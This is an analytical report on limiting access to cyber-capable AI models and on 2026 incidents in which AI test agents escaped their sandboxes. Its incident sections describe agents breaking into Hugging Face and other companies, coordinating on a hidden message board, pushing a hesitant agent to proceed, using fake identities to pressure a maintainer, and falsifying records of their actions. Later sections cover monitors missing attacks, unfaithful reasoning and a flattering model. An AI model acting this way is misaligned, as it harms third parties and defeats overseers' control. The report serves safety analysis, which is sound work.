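| 7 April | About 50 partners |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
| 27 June | Over 100 US institutions regained it after a two-week withdrawal |
| 21 August | Users of Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws |
| 6 October | Applicants who qualify for one of the three tiers |
| 30 November | Verified US public-sector teams on Amazon's government cloud |

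The restriction capped the number of users at each stage, but the cap rose quickly. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber capabilities, thousands of times as many as the original 50.

The number of users is also a poor guide to how much they can do. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) describes one analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen who used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in twelve days. The firm says this would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. An approved user who meant harm could presumably also work faster.

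### Tests of the tiers

Anthropic tested its tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt simulated cyber operations with several stages. There were ten challenges, and the model tried each one five times under each tier's safeguards. The results come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026):

| Access | Trials the safeguards blocked, out of 50 | Trials the model completed |
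|---|---|---|
| Public | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards. That is practically the same as the 68% under Red Team Access. For operations like these, the Red Team tier therefore depends almost entirely on admitting the right people and monitoring what they do. Real-time blocks remain for some actions, such as deploying ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

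The public result is encouraging, but 50 blocked trials out of 50 are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and the uncertainty is larger if attempts at the same challenge tend to have the same outcome. Ten fixed challenges are also weak evidence of how well the block works against someone who disguises their requests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some screening software misses a harmful request when a user splits it into innocent-looking steps or spreads it over several accounts.

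According to OpenAI's figures in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the general model GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of advanced cyber requests, such as requests for ways to get past a login. The version for the Daybreak Blue tier responded to 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for the Daybreak Red tier, responded to 95%. Blue removes the screening software around the model, but the model itself still refuses nearly all of these requests. A stolen Red account would therefore help a criminal with such attacks far more than a stolen Blue account would.

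OpenAI also restricted the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. Engadget reports in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that OpenAI paused work on the model in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out that Astra could build working attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers. The release in September began with vetted organisations (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). The general version refuses some cyber requests.

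Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, to selected Daybreak Red customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cyber tasks, including those that Astra didn't refuse. The restrictions on Astra limited who could use its cyber abilities, but OpenAI kept developing those abilities.

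### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable to the public with safeguards and gave a smaller group access to Mythos, which had some of those safeguards lifted.

A person who bypasses Fable's safeguards can use abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for Mythos users, without stealing an account. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release at this level would need highly robust safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. Fable was public by 12 June, when Anthropic withdrew both models after the US government raised concerns about a possible way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

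The public version of a paired model has the ability that its safeguards are meant to block, so the bound on what a member of the public can do is only as strong as those safeguards.

### A limit on time

A misuser who can't access one model may be able to wait for another. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

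Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. That gives a range of December 2026 to June 2027. The shorter estimates, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, would put an open equivalent between August and November 2026. An average lag may not apply to a model that was far ahead in one field, so the later dates are plausible for Mythos. The delay also continues if a rival matches Mythos but restricts access too, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber.

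Suppose releasing a model to everyone would cause three extra serious break-ins a month, and an open model of the same ability arrives five months later. Restricting access can prevent at most 15 break-ins, because from the sixth month attackers can use the open model and continuing to restrict the original does little. If the open model arrived after two months, the restriction could prevent at most six.

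The delay may be longer for an ability that others can't easily copy, such as one that depends on data only one company holds. Cyber skills are unlikely to be such an ability, since general improvements in programming seem to carry over to them.

The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in their software between April and July, and Anthropic found 5,500 more by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of the total have been rated critical or high severity so far. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some of them, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

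Finding a flaw doesn't protect anybody until somebody repairs it. Anthropic says that verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws has become the bottleneck. In the example, if defenders repaired enough software in five months to halve the later rate of break-ins, the restriction would keep preventing 1.5 break-ins a month after the open model arrived. If they only compiled a list of flaws, the restriction would prevent none after that point, and a thief who stole the list would have a guide to unrepaired software.

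In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues for equipping trusted defenders quickly and rejects limiting such models to a very small number of partners because "attackers will not wait". The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers also complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. Restricting access can thus slow defenders while attackers use other models.

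The objection is stronger the sooner an open model matches the restricted one. Until then, keeping misusers out has real value. Afterwards, the restriction mainly affects people who obey it, and the case for admitting most defenders becomes very strong.

### Stolen accounts and copied behaviour

A misuser may not need to wait for his own access if he can use somebody else's. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that users with special access follow strict security practices, because malicious actors could otherwise reach the less protected model through them.

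Each new approved user adds a possible way in. If every organisation had a one in 1,000 chance a year of losing control of its account, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such loss would grow like this:

| Approved organisations | Chance of at least one stolen account in a year |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

These rates are invented, but the pattern holds for any small risk per organisation. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Hardware keys and approved networks lower the risk for each participant, but adding participants raises the total risk.

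There is little public evidence of actual thefts from these programmes. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) reports that US authorities were concerned that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5, but it doesn't establish that a theft took place or how far any access went.

Monitoring can catch an intruder who has already gained access, but it needs records. Anthropic's programme generally requires customers to let the company retain data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without data retention are exempt until Anthropic offers a way to store the records on the customer's own systems. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that detailed monitoring may be inappropriate for users who handle classified material. Developers may therefore monitor some of the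 most sensitive work the least.

Somebody can also copy a model's behaviour without having its weights, by sending it many questions, collecting the answers and training another model on them. This is distillation without the developer's consent. The copy may be worse than the original, but it belongs to the copier, who can leave out the safeguards.

Rate limits and identity checks together slow down copying a model by training on its answers. If a copier needs a million answers and each account can get 1,000 a day, one account would take 1,000 days, but 100 accounts would take ten, so it matters that identity checks make extra accounts harder to open. Refusals also help, because a public model that declines advanced cyber requests gives a copier few answers of that kind to train on. Copying that skill would probably require an approved account or a way around the safeguards.

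### From effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate harm from the effort that safeguards require of a misuser. Its example is a hypothetical assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

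The developer protects the assistant with refusal training, identity checks, software that screens requests and answers, account bans and rewards for people who report weaknesses. Experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered. The developer then pays a red team to get past the safeguards and obtain those answers, and records how many requests each member gets answered and how long that takes.

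The main test doesn't enforce bans because they would keep interrupting this work. Instead, the testers add time to a member's score whenever the system would have banned the account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

The next step converts time into risk. Experts estimate how many novices attempt the harm each year, how long they are willing to spend, how likely an attempt is to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success does. Safeguards enter the calculation by adding time:

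time needed with safeguards = time needed without them + time spent getting past them

Suppose the harm is a ransomware attack on a hospital. Ten novices a year attempt it, an attempt has a 30% chance of success once the preparation is complete and none before, and a success costs €50 million. A novice needs answers to 200 requests at 10 a day, which takes 20 days. The red team finds that getting past the safeguards for all 200 takes another 60 days. Expected harm is 10 × the share who persist × 30% × €50 million:

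| Situation | Days needed | Novices who would persist that long | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 2% | €3 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 40% | €60 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 80 | 5% | €7.5 million |

The assistant adds €57 million of harm a year without safeguards and €4.5 million with them. If the developer's threshold for added harm is €5 million, the developer may release the assistant with the safeguards. The printed formula in Clymer and colleagues uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant even when there is no assistant. This must be a mistake, because the paper defines a separate curve for that case.

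The result depends on the safeguards continuing to work. If someone published a trick that cut the extra time from 60 days to 10, and 30% of novices would persist for the resulting 30 days, expected harm would rise to €45 million. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team continue working after release. When the estimate approaches the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or, in extreme cases, restrict access.

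Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily and tested it with a simulation. In the example, a trick that defeats every safeguard appears overnight, but risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attackers need time to use the trick. A month would be too slow for a harm that takes only days, and they do not resolve that case. They also describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. In the hospital example, if 10% of novices rather than 5% would persist for 80 days, the added harm would be €12 million and the assistant would fail.

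A stolen account with the safeguards lifted removes the extra 60 days. With these figures, a novice's chance of carrying out the attack rises from 1.5% (5% × 30%) to 12% (40% × 30%), and the expected damage from €750,000 to €6 million. An estimate for the public version therefore can't be used for the access programme as a whole.

### Why the calculation needs a named misuse

Every input to the hospital example is specific to ransomware. The experts can write the 200 requests, count the likely attackers and estimate the damage only because they know what the attackers want to do.

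The safety case also claims that the assistant can't raise risk above the threshold by any route except the named one. This claim rests on experts' judgement of tests for dangerous capabilities. Suppose the assistant can also write letters that persuade patients to hand over their bank details. This takes only two requests, so getting past the safeguards might add less than a day, and thousands of people might try it. If nobody thought of this route, the €4.5 million doesn't include it.

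Clymer and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that developers test a harm that is especially easy to get help with. If the red team can't get answers for that one, it probably can't get them for other harms in the same category. This extends the evidence to unnamed misuses that resemble the tested one, but it gives much less assurance about a misuse that looks like ordinary work, such as writing a polite letter.

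Some of the safeguards are generic. Closed weights let the developer withdraw the assistant whatever the misuse is, and identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return. But both help only after someone notices the misuse, and software trained to detect ransomware may not flag the letters.

### A thousand approved organisations

None of the developer's lists include third parties. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 organisations, each with 20 employees who use the model, for 20,000 users in total. One organisation is a water company that serves a million people. Its staff ask the model to test the software that controls the pumps, but the model restarts the live pumps by mistake and the water supply fails for six hours. The failure affects 50 times as many people as the model has users.

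If the developer approved only 100 organisations, the number of users would fall by 90%, but the exposed population would still be a million if the water company stayed on the list. It probably would, because such programmes favour organisations that run essential services. Anthropic estimates that, for most of its partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. If that is true of even 100 partners, the total is more than 10 billion, above the world's population, so many people must depend on more than one partner.

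Giving fewer organisations access makes an accident somewhere less likely, but it does not reduce the size of the worst accident. If each organisation has a one in 1,000 chance of an accident in a year, the chance of at least one is 63% with 1,000 organisations and about 10% with 100.

Approved users can also deliberately extend a model's reach. According to Engadget, OpenAI's Daybreak partners include Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare, which will use the models to protect their own customers. If a security firm used a model on the systems of 500 clients that each serve 10,000 people, one approval would expose up to five million people.

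The model may also act outside the system that the user has authority to test. In a test with a tempting target outside the permitted scope, GPT-6 Cyber left the target alone 99.93% of the time without special instructions, and every time with them. Its predecessor did so 94.49% of the time without them. If the model encountered ten comparable targets a year at each of the 1,000 organisations, GPT-6 Cyber's rate without special instructions would still mean about seven violations a year, and each could affect people unconnected to the organisation. The real rate could be higher or lower, since OpenAI designed the test target.

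Third parties can also benefit from restricted access. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser, and Mozilla has sent many of the fixes to the browser's users, most of whom will never have a Daybreak account.

Only the system on which the approved organisation uses the model can cap the number of people exposed. The water company could connect the model only to a copy of the control software, so that a mistaken restart would affect no customers. If it needs to test the live pumps, it could divide the network into 20 zones of 50,000 people and let the model act on one zone until a member of staff authorises the next. A bad command could then cut off at most 50,000 people, if the zones don't share a reservoir or a power supply.

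## Incident reports of AI agents that reached outside systems

Like the zones of the water network, a test environment for AI agents limits harm only if its boundary holds. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents in their security tests had acted on third parties' computers or accounts.

A barrier between a test and the internet is a generic safeguard because an agent that can't reach outside systems can't harm them, whatever it is trying to do. OpenAI's agents got through such a barrier. Anthropic believed it had one, but a misconfiguration left the test connected to the internet. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access.

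### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Each agent has to break into a flawed program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. But they could install software through an internal package service, which all the agents shared and which had its own internet connection.

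Agents misused the service long before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent left a note there on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file, and by 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet. OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct internet access but left them a tool that could go online for them, much like the confused deputies in agent frameworks with poor authorisation.

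Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signals. An internal team saw the messages and the internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the ExploitGym agents, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents crashed the package service, and the next day OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator control of it.

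OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and withdrew the agents' credentials. But the leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again through another flaw.

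Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of the systems that process its datasets, copied four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials. In less than 13 hours, they got from one of these systems to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running.

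Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 found and used the message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

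Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses language models to sort its security alerts. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI revealed agents attacking the company's research network. The next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, realised the two incidents were connected, and informed Hugging Face. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in began and 54 days after agents had first reached the internet.

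Investigators still disagree about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face believes they were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already worked out their flags but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

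A list of hazards written in June would have been very unlikely to include agents attacking another company to find out how their exam was marked. An effective barrier would have stopped the attack even if nobody had foreseen it.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which the Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, the models broke into the systems of three organisations, first in April. On 23 July Anthropic began the review and stopped its cyber tests. It had identified all three cases by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July.

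In each case the agent had to find a flag on a fictional network set up by an outside company, Irregular. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but the machines were online without Anthropic or Irregular knowing. The agents therefore didn't need to break out of anything, and they used only basic attack techniques.

In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry of Python software, where it stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research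 model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real but continued. Mythos 5 considered that possibility but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic thinks newer models may behave better but acknowledges that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

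A model's decision to stop can reduce harm but doesn't bound it. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated because attacking Hugging Face seemed unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline on the message board. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents could manipulate one another.

Anthropic found the fourth case in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access, according to Anthropic's later assessment of all four incidents.

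### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them. It left the agents' internet access on so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

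In the most serious sequence, an agent proposed malicious code for a real open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press a maintainer, one of the volunteers who decide which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent people messages and files to get them to run malicious code, and left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents. Later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

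On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes, and within about an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but concludes that in several cases the outcome depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

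The organisations running the tests took very different times to notice:

| Case | When agents acted on outside systems | When the organisation running the test noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 8 days |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April onwards | 24 July | Roughly 3 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | At least 6 months |
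| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 3 days |

### Five questions about each case

For each case, we can ask whether any limit capped how severe the harm was, how many people it reached, how long it lasted or how much of it was irreversible, and whether any limit made the event less likely. The table leaves out Anthropic's fourth case.

| Did a limit… | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three cases | AISI |
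|---|---|---|---|
| cap severity? | No | No | Partly: the code needed a maintainer's approval, and AISI's other systems stayed isolated |
| cap the people reached? | No | No | No |
| cap the duration? | Unclear: many runs ended on 12 July for unknown reasons | Only for the malicious package, online for about an hour | Partly: staff ended all runs within an hour, but on the fourth day |
| cap the irreversible part? | No | No | No |
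| make the event less likely? | Probably, but not by enough | No, because the intended barrier was missing | No, because internet access was on |

**Likelihood.** OpenAI's barrier made a break-out harder. Its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to go online on 9 July, and agents had to find previously unknown flaws to get out. But the barrier had to withstand tens of thousands of agents, and one that found a way out could tell the others through the message board.

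A limit on how long each agent could work would probably have helped. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to join the message board, and it had given some agents far more room to reason than its public products allow because it wanted to measure the most they could do. Most of the tasks discussed on the board had never been solved by any model, so a limit, or an easy way to report a task as impossible, might have stopped those agents before they tried something else. This fits Bouke's model, in which an agent that can neither complete a task nor give up will eventually escape.

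**Severity.** Hugging Face's permissions blocked one GPT-5.6 Sol agent that had taken over a system when it tried to read other parts of the network. This didn't cap the loss, because agents running on OpenAI's internal model obtained administrator access by other routes.

At AISI, the approval rule worked better because it applied at a single point. The agent could propose code to the open-source project but couldn't add it without a maintainer's approval. As with a payment that needs staff approval, this barrier holds only while the person refuses, and the agent was trying to change the maintainer's mind.

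**Exposed population.** None of the victims had any connection to the tests. Mythos 5 had no information about the security company until the company's scanner ran the package. A limit on how many outside addresses an agent may contact could be set without a list of hazards. A cap of 100 addresses per run would have ended the research model's search about 1% of the way through. The research model might still have found one weak target, and the cap wouldn't have stopped Mythos 5, which needed few addresses to reach many people. AISI is now building finer network controls into its simulated networks.

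**Duration.** Nobody at OpenAI ended the attack while it was under way. Many agents' runs ended at the same time early on 12 July, and the activity then declined, but Wijk and colleagues don't know why the runs ended. If the runs had hit a time limit, a generic safeguard shortened the attack without anybody noticing. Hugging Face was also responding in that period. It estimates that agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems (Hugging Face's later timeline).

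Limiting the length of each run doesn't help much if agents can leave material for later agents to use. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model regained administrator control using material that earlier agents had left in the package service. Reused accounts at AISI caused the same problem on a smaller scale. Time limits therefore have to apply to what agents store as well as to their runs, for instance by erasing shared storage between tests.

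AISI and OpenAI both received alerts about their tests. AISI stopped everything within an hour and then investigated, while OpenAI's staff investigated the 27 June alert and let the test continue. If OpenAI had instead paused the test until staff understood the message board, the attack would probably not have happened as it did.

Safety filters slowed Hugging Face's response. When it sent its attack records to commercial models for analysis, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. A company without the staff or computers to do this would have taken longer, which supports the complaint that access restrictions can slow defenders down.

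**Reversibility.** Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and found no sign that agents had altered its public models or datasets. AISI and GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, removed what the agent had left there. These steps restored the systems, but nobody can make copied data secret again. Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention reduces irreversible harm, which fits these cases well except for the malicious code that a maintainer rejected in time.

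### "The safeguards were off"

All three organisations reply that the tests don't represent normal use. Testers switch off the software that normally blocks dangerous requests so that they can measure the most a model can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the models in its own tests and in AISI's were "intentionally running without cyber safeguards". It maintains that the safeguards on Anthropic's public models would have blocked what happened. AISI adds that the configurations it tested aren't commercially available, and that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

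After the incident, OpenAI wrote a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. The instructions and software of its commercial products could reduce this tendency by more than a factor of 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

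The reply is a good reason not to apply the rates in these tests to an ordinary chatbot, but it is a much weaker defense of the barriers. Once testers switch off the other safeguards, safety depends almost entirely on the sandbox, and Anthropic accepts that such tests are safe only with proper containment. A sandbox doesn't bound the risk if it is secure only when the model inside it behaves well.

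OpenAI's experiments are also preliminary, and it refined its monitoring after studying this incident, so the system may do worse on new kinds of misbehaviour. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack. In the incident, a single agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for all the others.

Some customers, such as those with Anthropic's Red Team Access, also use models with fewer safeguards. These customers are supposed to attack only systems they have authority over, but the Anthropic cases show how an agent can attack a stranger's system when everyone involved believes the target is part of the exercise.

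### What the case reports can't measure

When a safeguard works, nobody is harmed and usually nobody writes an incident report. This is true whether a sandbox blocks 1,000 attempts to reach the internet, a payment limit rejects a wrong refund, or an email permission stops a leak. OpenAI mentions various unsuccessful attacks but doesn't give a number to compare with the successful ones. Incident reports therefore show that a barrier can fail, but not that barriers usually do.

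The incident reports also don't give a rate per use. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. But the 141,006 includes every run in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access, so it may include many on machines where the block worked. If only 1,000 runs had a live connection, the rate among those would be six in 1,000.

AISI's rate is 10 in 122 runs, or about 8%. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10, in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for one, in 35 runs. The other five models had none. Even these figures describe one unusual test, because some tasks were misconfigured so that the agent believed it couldn't succeed within the rules, and some agents built on others' work. A retailer couldn't use either rate to estimate how often its refund agents will attack somebody.

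Nobody knows how many incidents remain undiscovered. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic looked for them only because OpenAI had published its own case, and found the fourth by chance. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic has since extended the search to 481 million transcripts without finding another. That is reassuring about Anthropic, although an automated search can miss incidents, and this one doesn't cover companies that haven't searched or people who run open-weight models at home.

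AISI's discovery was also partly luck. An agent's use of an anonymity network triggered the alert, so an agent that sent its messages over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Even a thorough investigation of an incident leaves gaps. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, but only those it could recover. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they relied heavily on AI agents to go through them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They found that in about 7% of the transcripts the agent had successfully falsified part of the record of its actions, always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see.

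The investigators also worked within limits set by OpenAI. They spent six days at the company, mostly on events between 7 and 13 July. Their scope excluded the message boards that formed during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove confidential details, although according to the report any important removals are marked. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they made some judgement calls partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. This makes companies more likely to report future incidents, but the public learns somewhat less about this one.

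METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. To calculate an incident rate, companies would also have to record the number of runs, the limits in force during each run, and the attempts those limits stopped.

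## Records of shutting down AI systems and undoing their actions

When OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026, they could no longer break into anything, but stopping them did not undo their copying of data from Hugging Face. An operator may be able to prevent a system from doing new harm without being able to undo the harm it has already done, or the reverse.

For example, if the purchasing agent has set up a mistaken weekly order, the order continues after the agent is shut down. Cancelling it stops further deliveries, but the company still has to persuade the supplier to take back what has already arrived.

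### Detection, decision and execution

A harmful system keeps running until somebody notices the problem, decides to stop it and carries out the decision:

time to stop = detection + decision + execution

Suppose the retailer's refund agents malfunction and pay out the maximum of $100,000 an hour. Staff notice after four hours, take 30 minutes to decide and need 15 minutes to cut off every agent, so the retailer loses $475,000. An instant decision would have saved $50,000, and noticing after two hours would have saved $200,000.

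Shutdown bounds duration only if all three parts have a maximum. Detection usually has none, so the retailer also lets its agents' access expire. The difference between noticing and stopping also came up in August 2026, when the Office of Congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked OpenAI in a letter both when it first learned of the Hugging Face incident and when it fully stopped the agent.

### OpenAI's two 30-minute windows

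OpenAI replied on 31 August that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to a Reuters account of the letter in The Indian Express, *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. According to the company's technical report on the incident, monitoring software examines the models' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

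Together the two windows allow an hour, plus the time it takes to carry out the pause. The refund agents could cost the retailer up to $100,000 in that hour. The hour starts only when the monitor detects a problem, so if it takes three hours to detect a pattern in the refunds, the retailer could lose up to another $300,000 before the hour begins.

The most useful part of the new rule is probably that staff who are unsure need a reason to continue instead of a reason to stop. Casar (2026) complains that OpenAI let its tests continue after the warnings of 27 June and 5 July.

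The windows are still targets that people can miss. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if the staff on call don't respond within a short period, and that it eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Fully autonomous shutdown would remove almost all of the decision time, but false alarms would stop some harmless work.

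Faster decisions don't help when the monitor misses the problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks in every run and missed 20 in every run. Anthropic designed these attacks specially, so the figures don't show how often monitoring would miss an ordinary fault. But for the 20 attacks it always missed, the two 30-minute windows would never have started.

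Monitors that read a model's reasoning also depend on that reasoning being honest. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its actual goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

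### How long three shutdowns took

| Case | Until someone noticed | Until the decision to stop | Until everything had stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 2 days | Less than a day | About a day |
| OpenAI's research model, May to July 2026 | A few days at most | More than 7 weeks | 10 days |
| AISI's security tests, July 2026 | 3 days | Less than an hour, including the time to stop | |

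In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

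Some expert testers had told OpenAI before the release that the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it anyway because its other tests looked good. The delay therefore came from the company's decision, since testers had already noticed the problem.

The rollback fully restored the earlier model, but it couldn't undo the effects of advice the flattering version had already given. For example, if a user had quit her job that weekend because ChatGPT called her business plan brilliant, the rollback would not have reversed her resignation.

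In the Hugging Face case, the decision took longest. An internal OpenAI team saw the internet access in late May, but OpenAI stopped the agents' test for good only after the alert on 19 July.

Carrying out the decision took longer than one might expect for software on the company's own servers. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test from running. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the family of models involved, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and those derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version of the model, which had little traffic.

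An operator can only stop copies it knows about. Axios writes that there is "no single plug to pull" because powerful systems run across many computers. Some companies therefore cut off what an agent needs instead of looking for the agent. Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, blocks the credentials of a single request, session or agent, or of a whole company account. Salesforce claims the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for services that check those credentials, but the block can't affect a service where the agent has obtained a different login.

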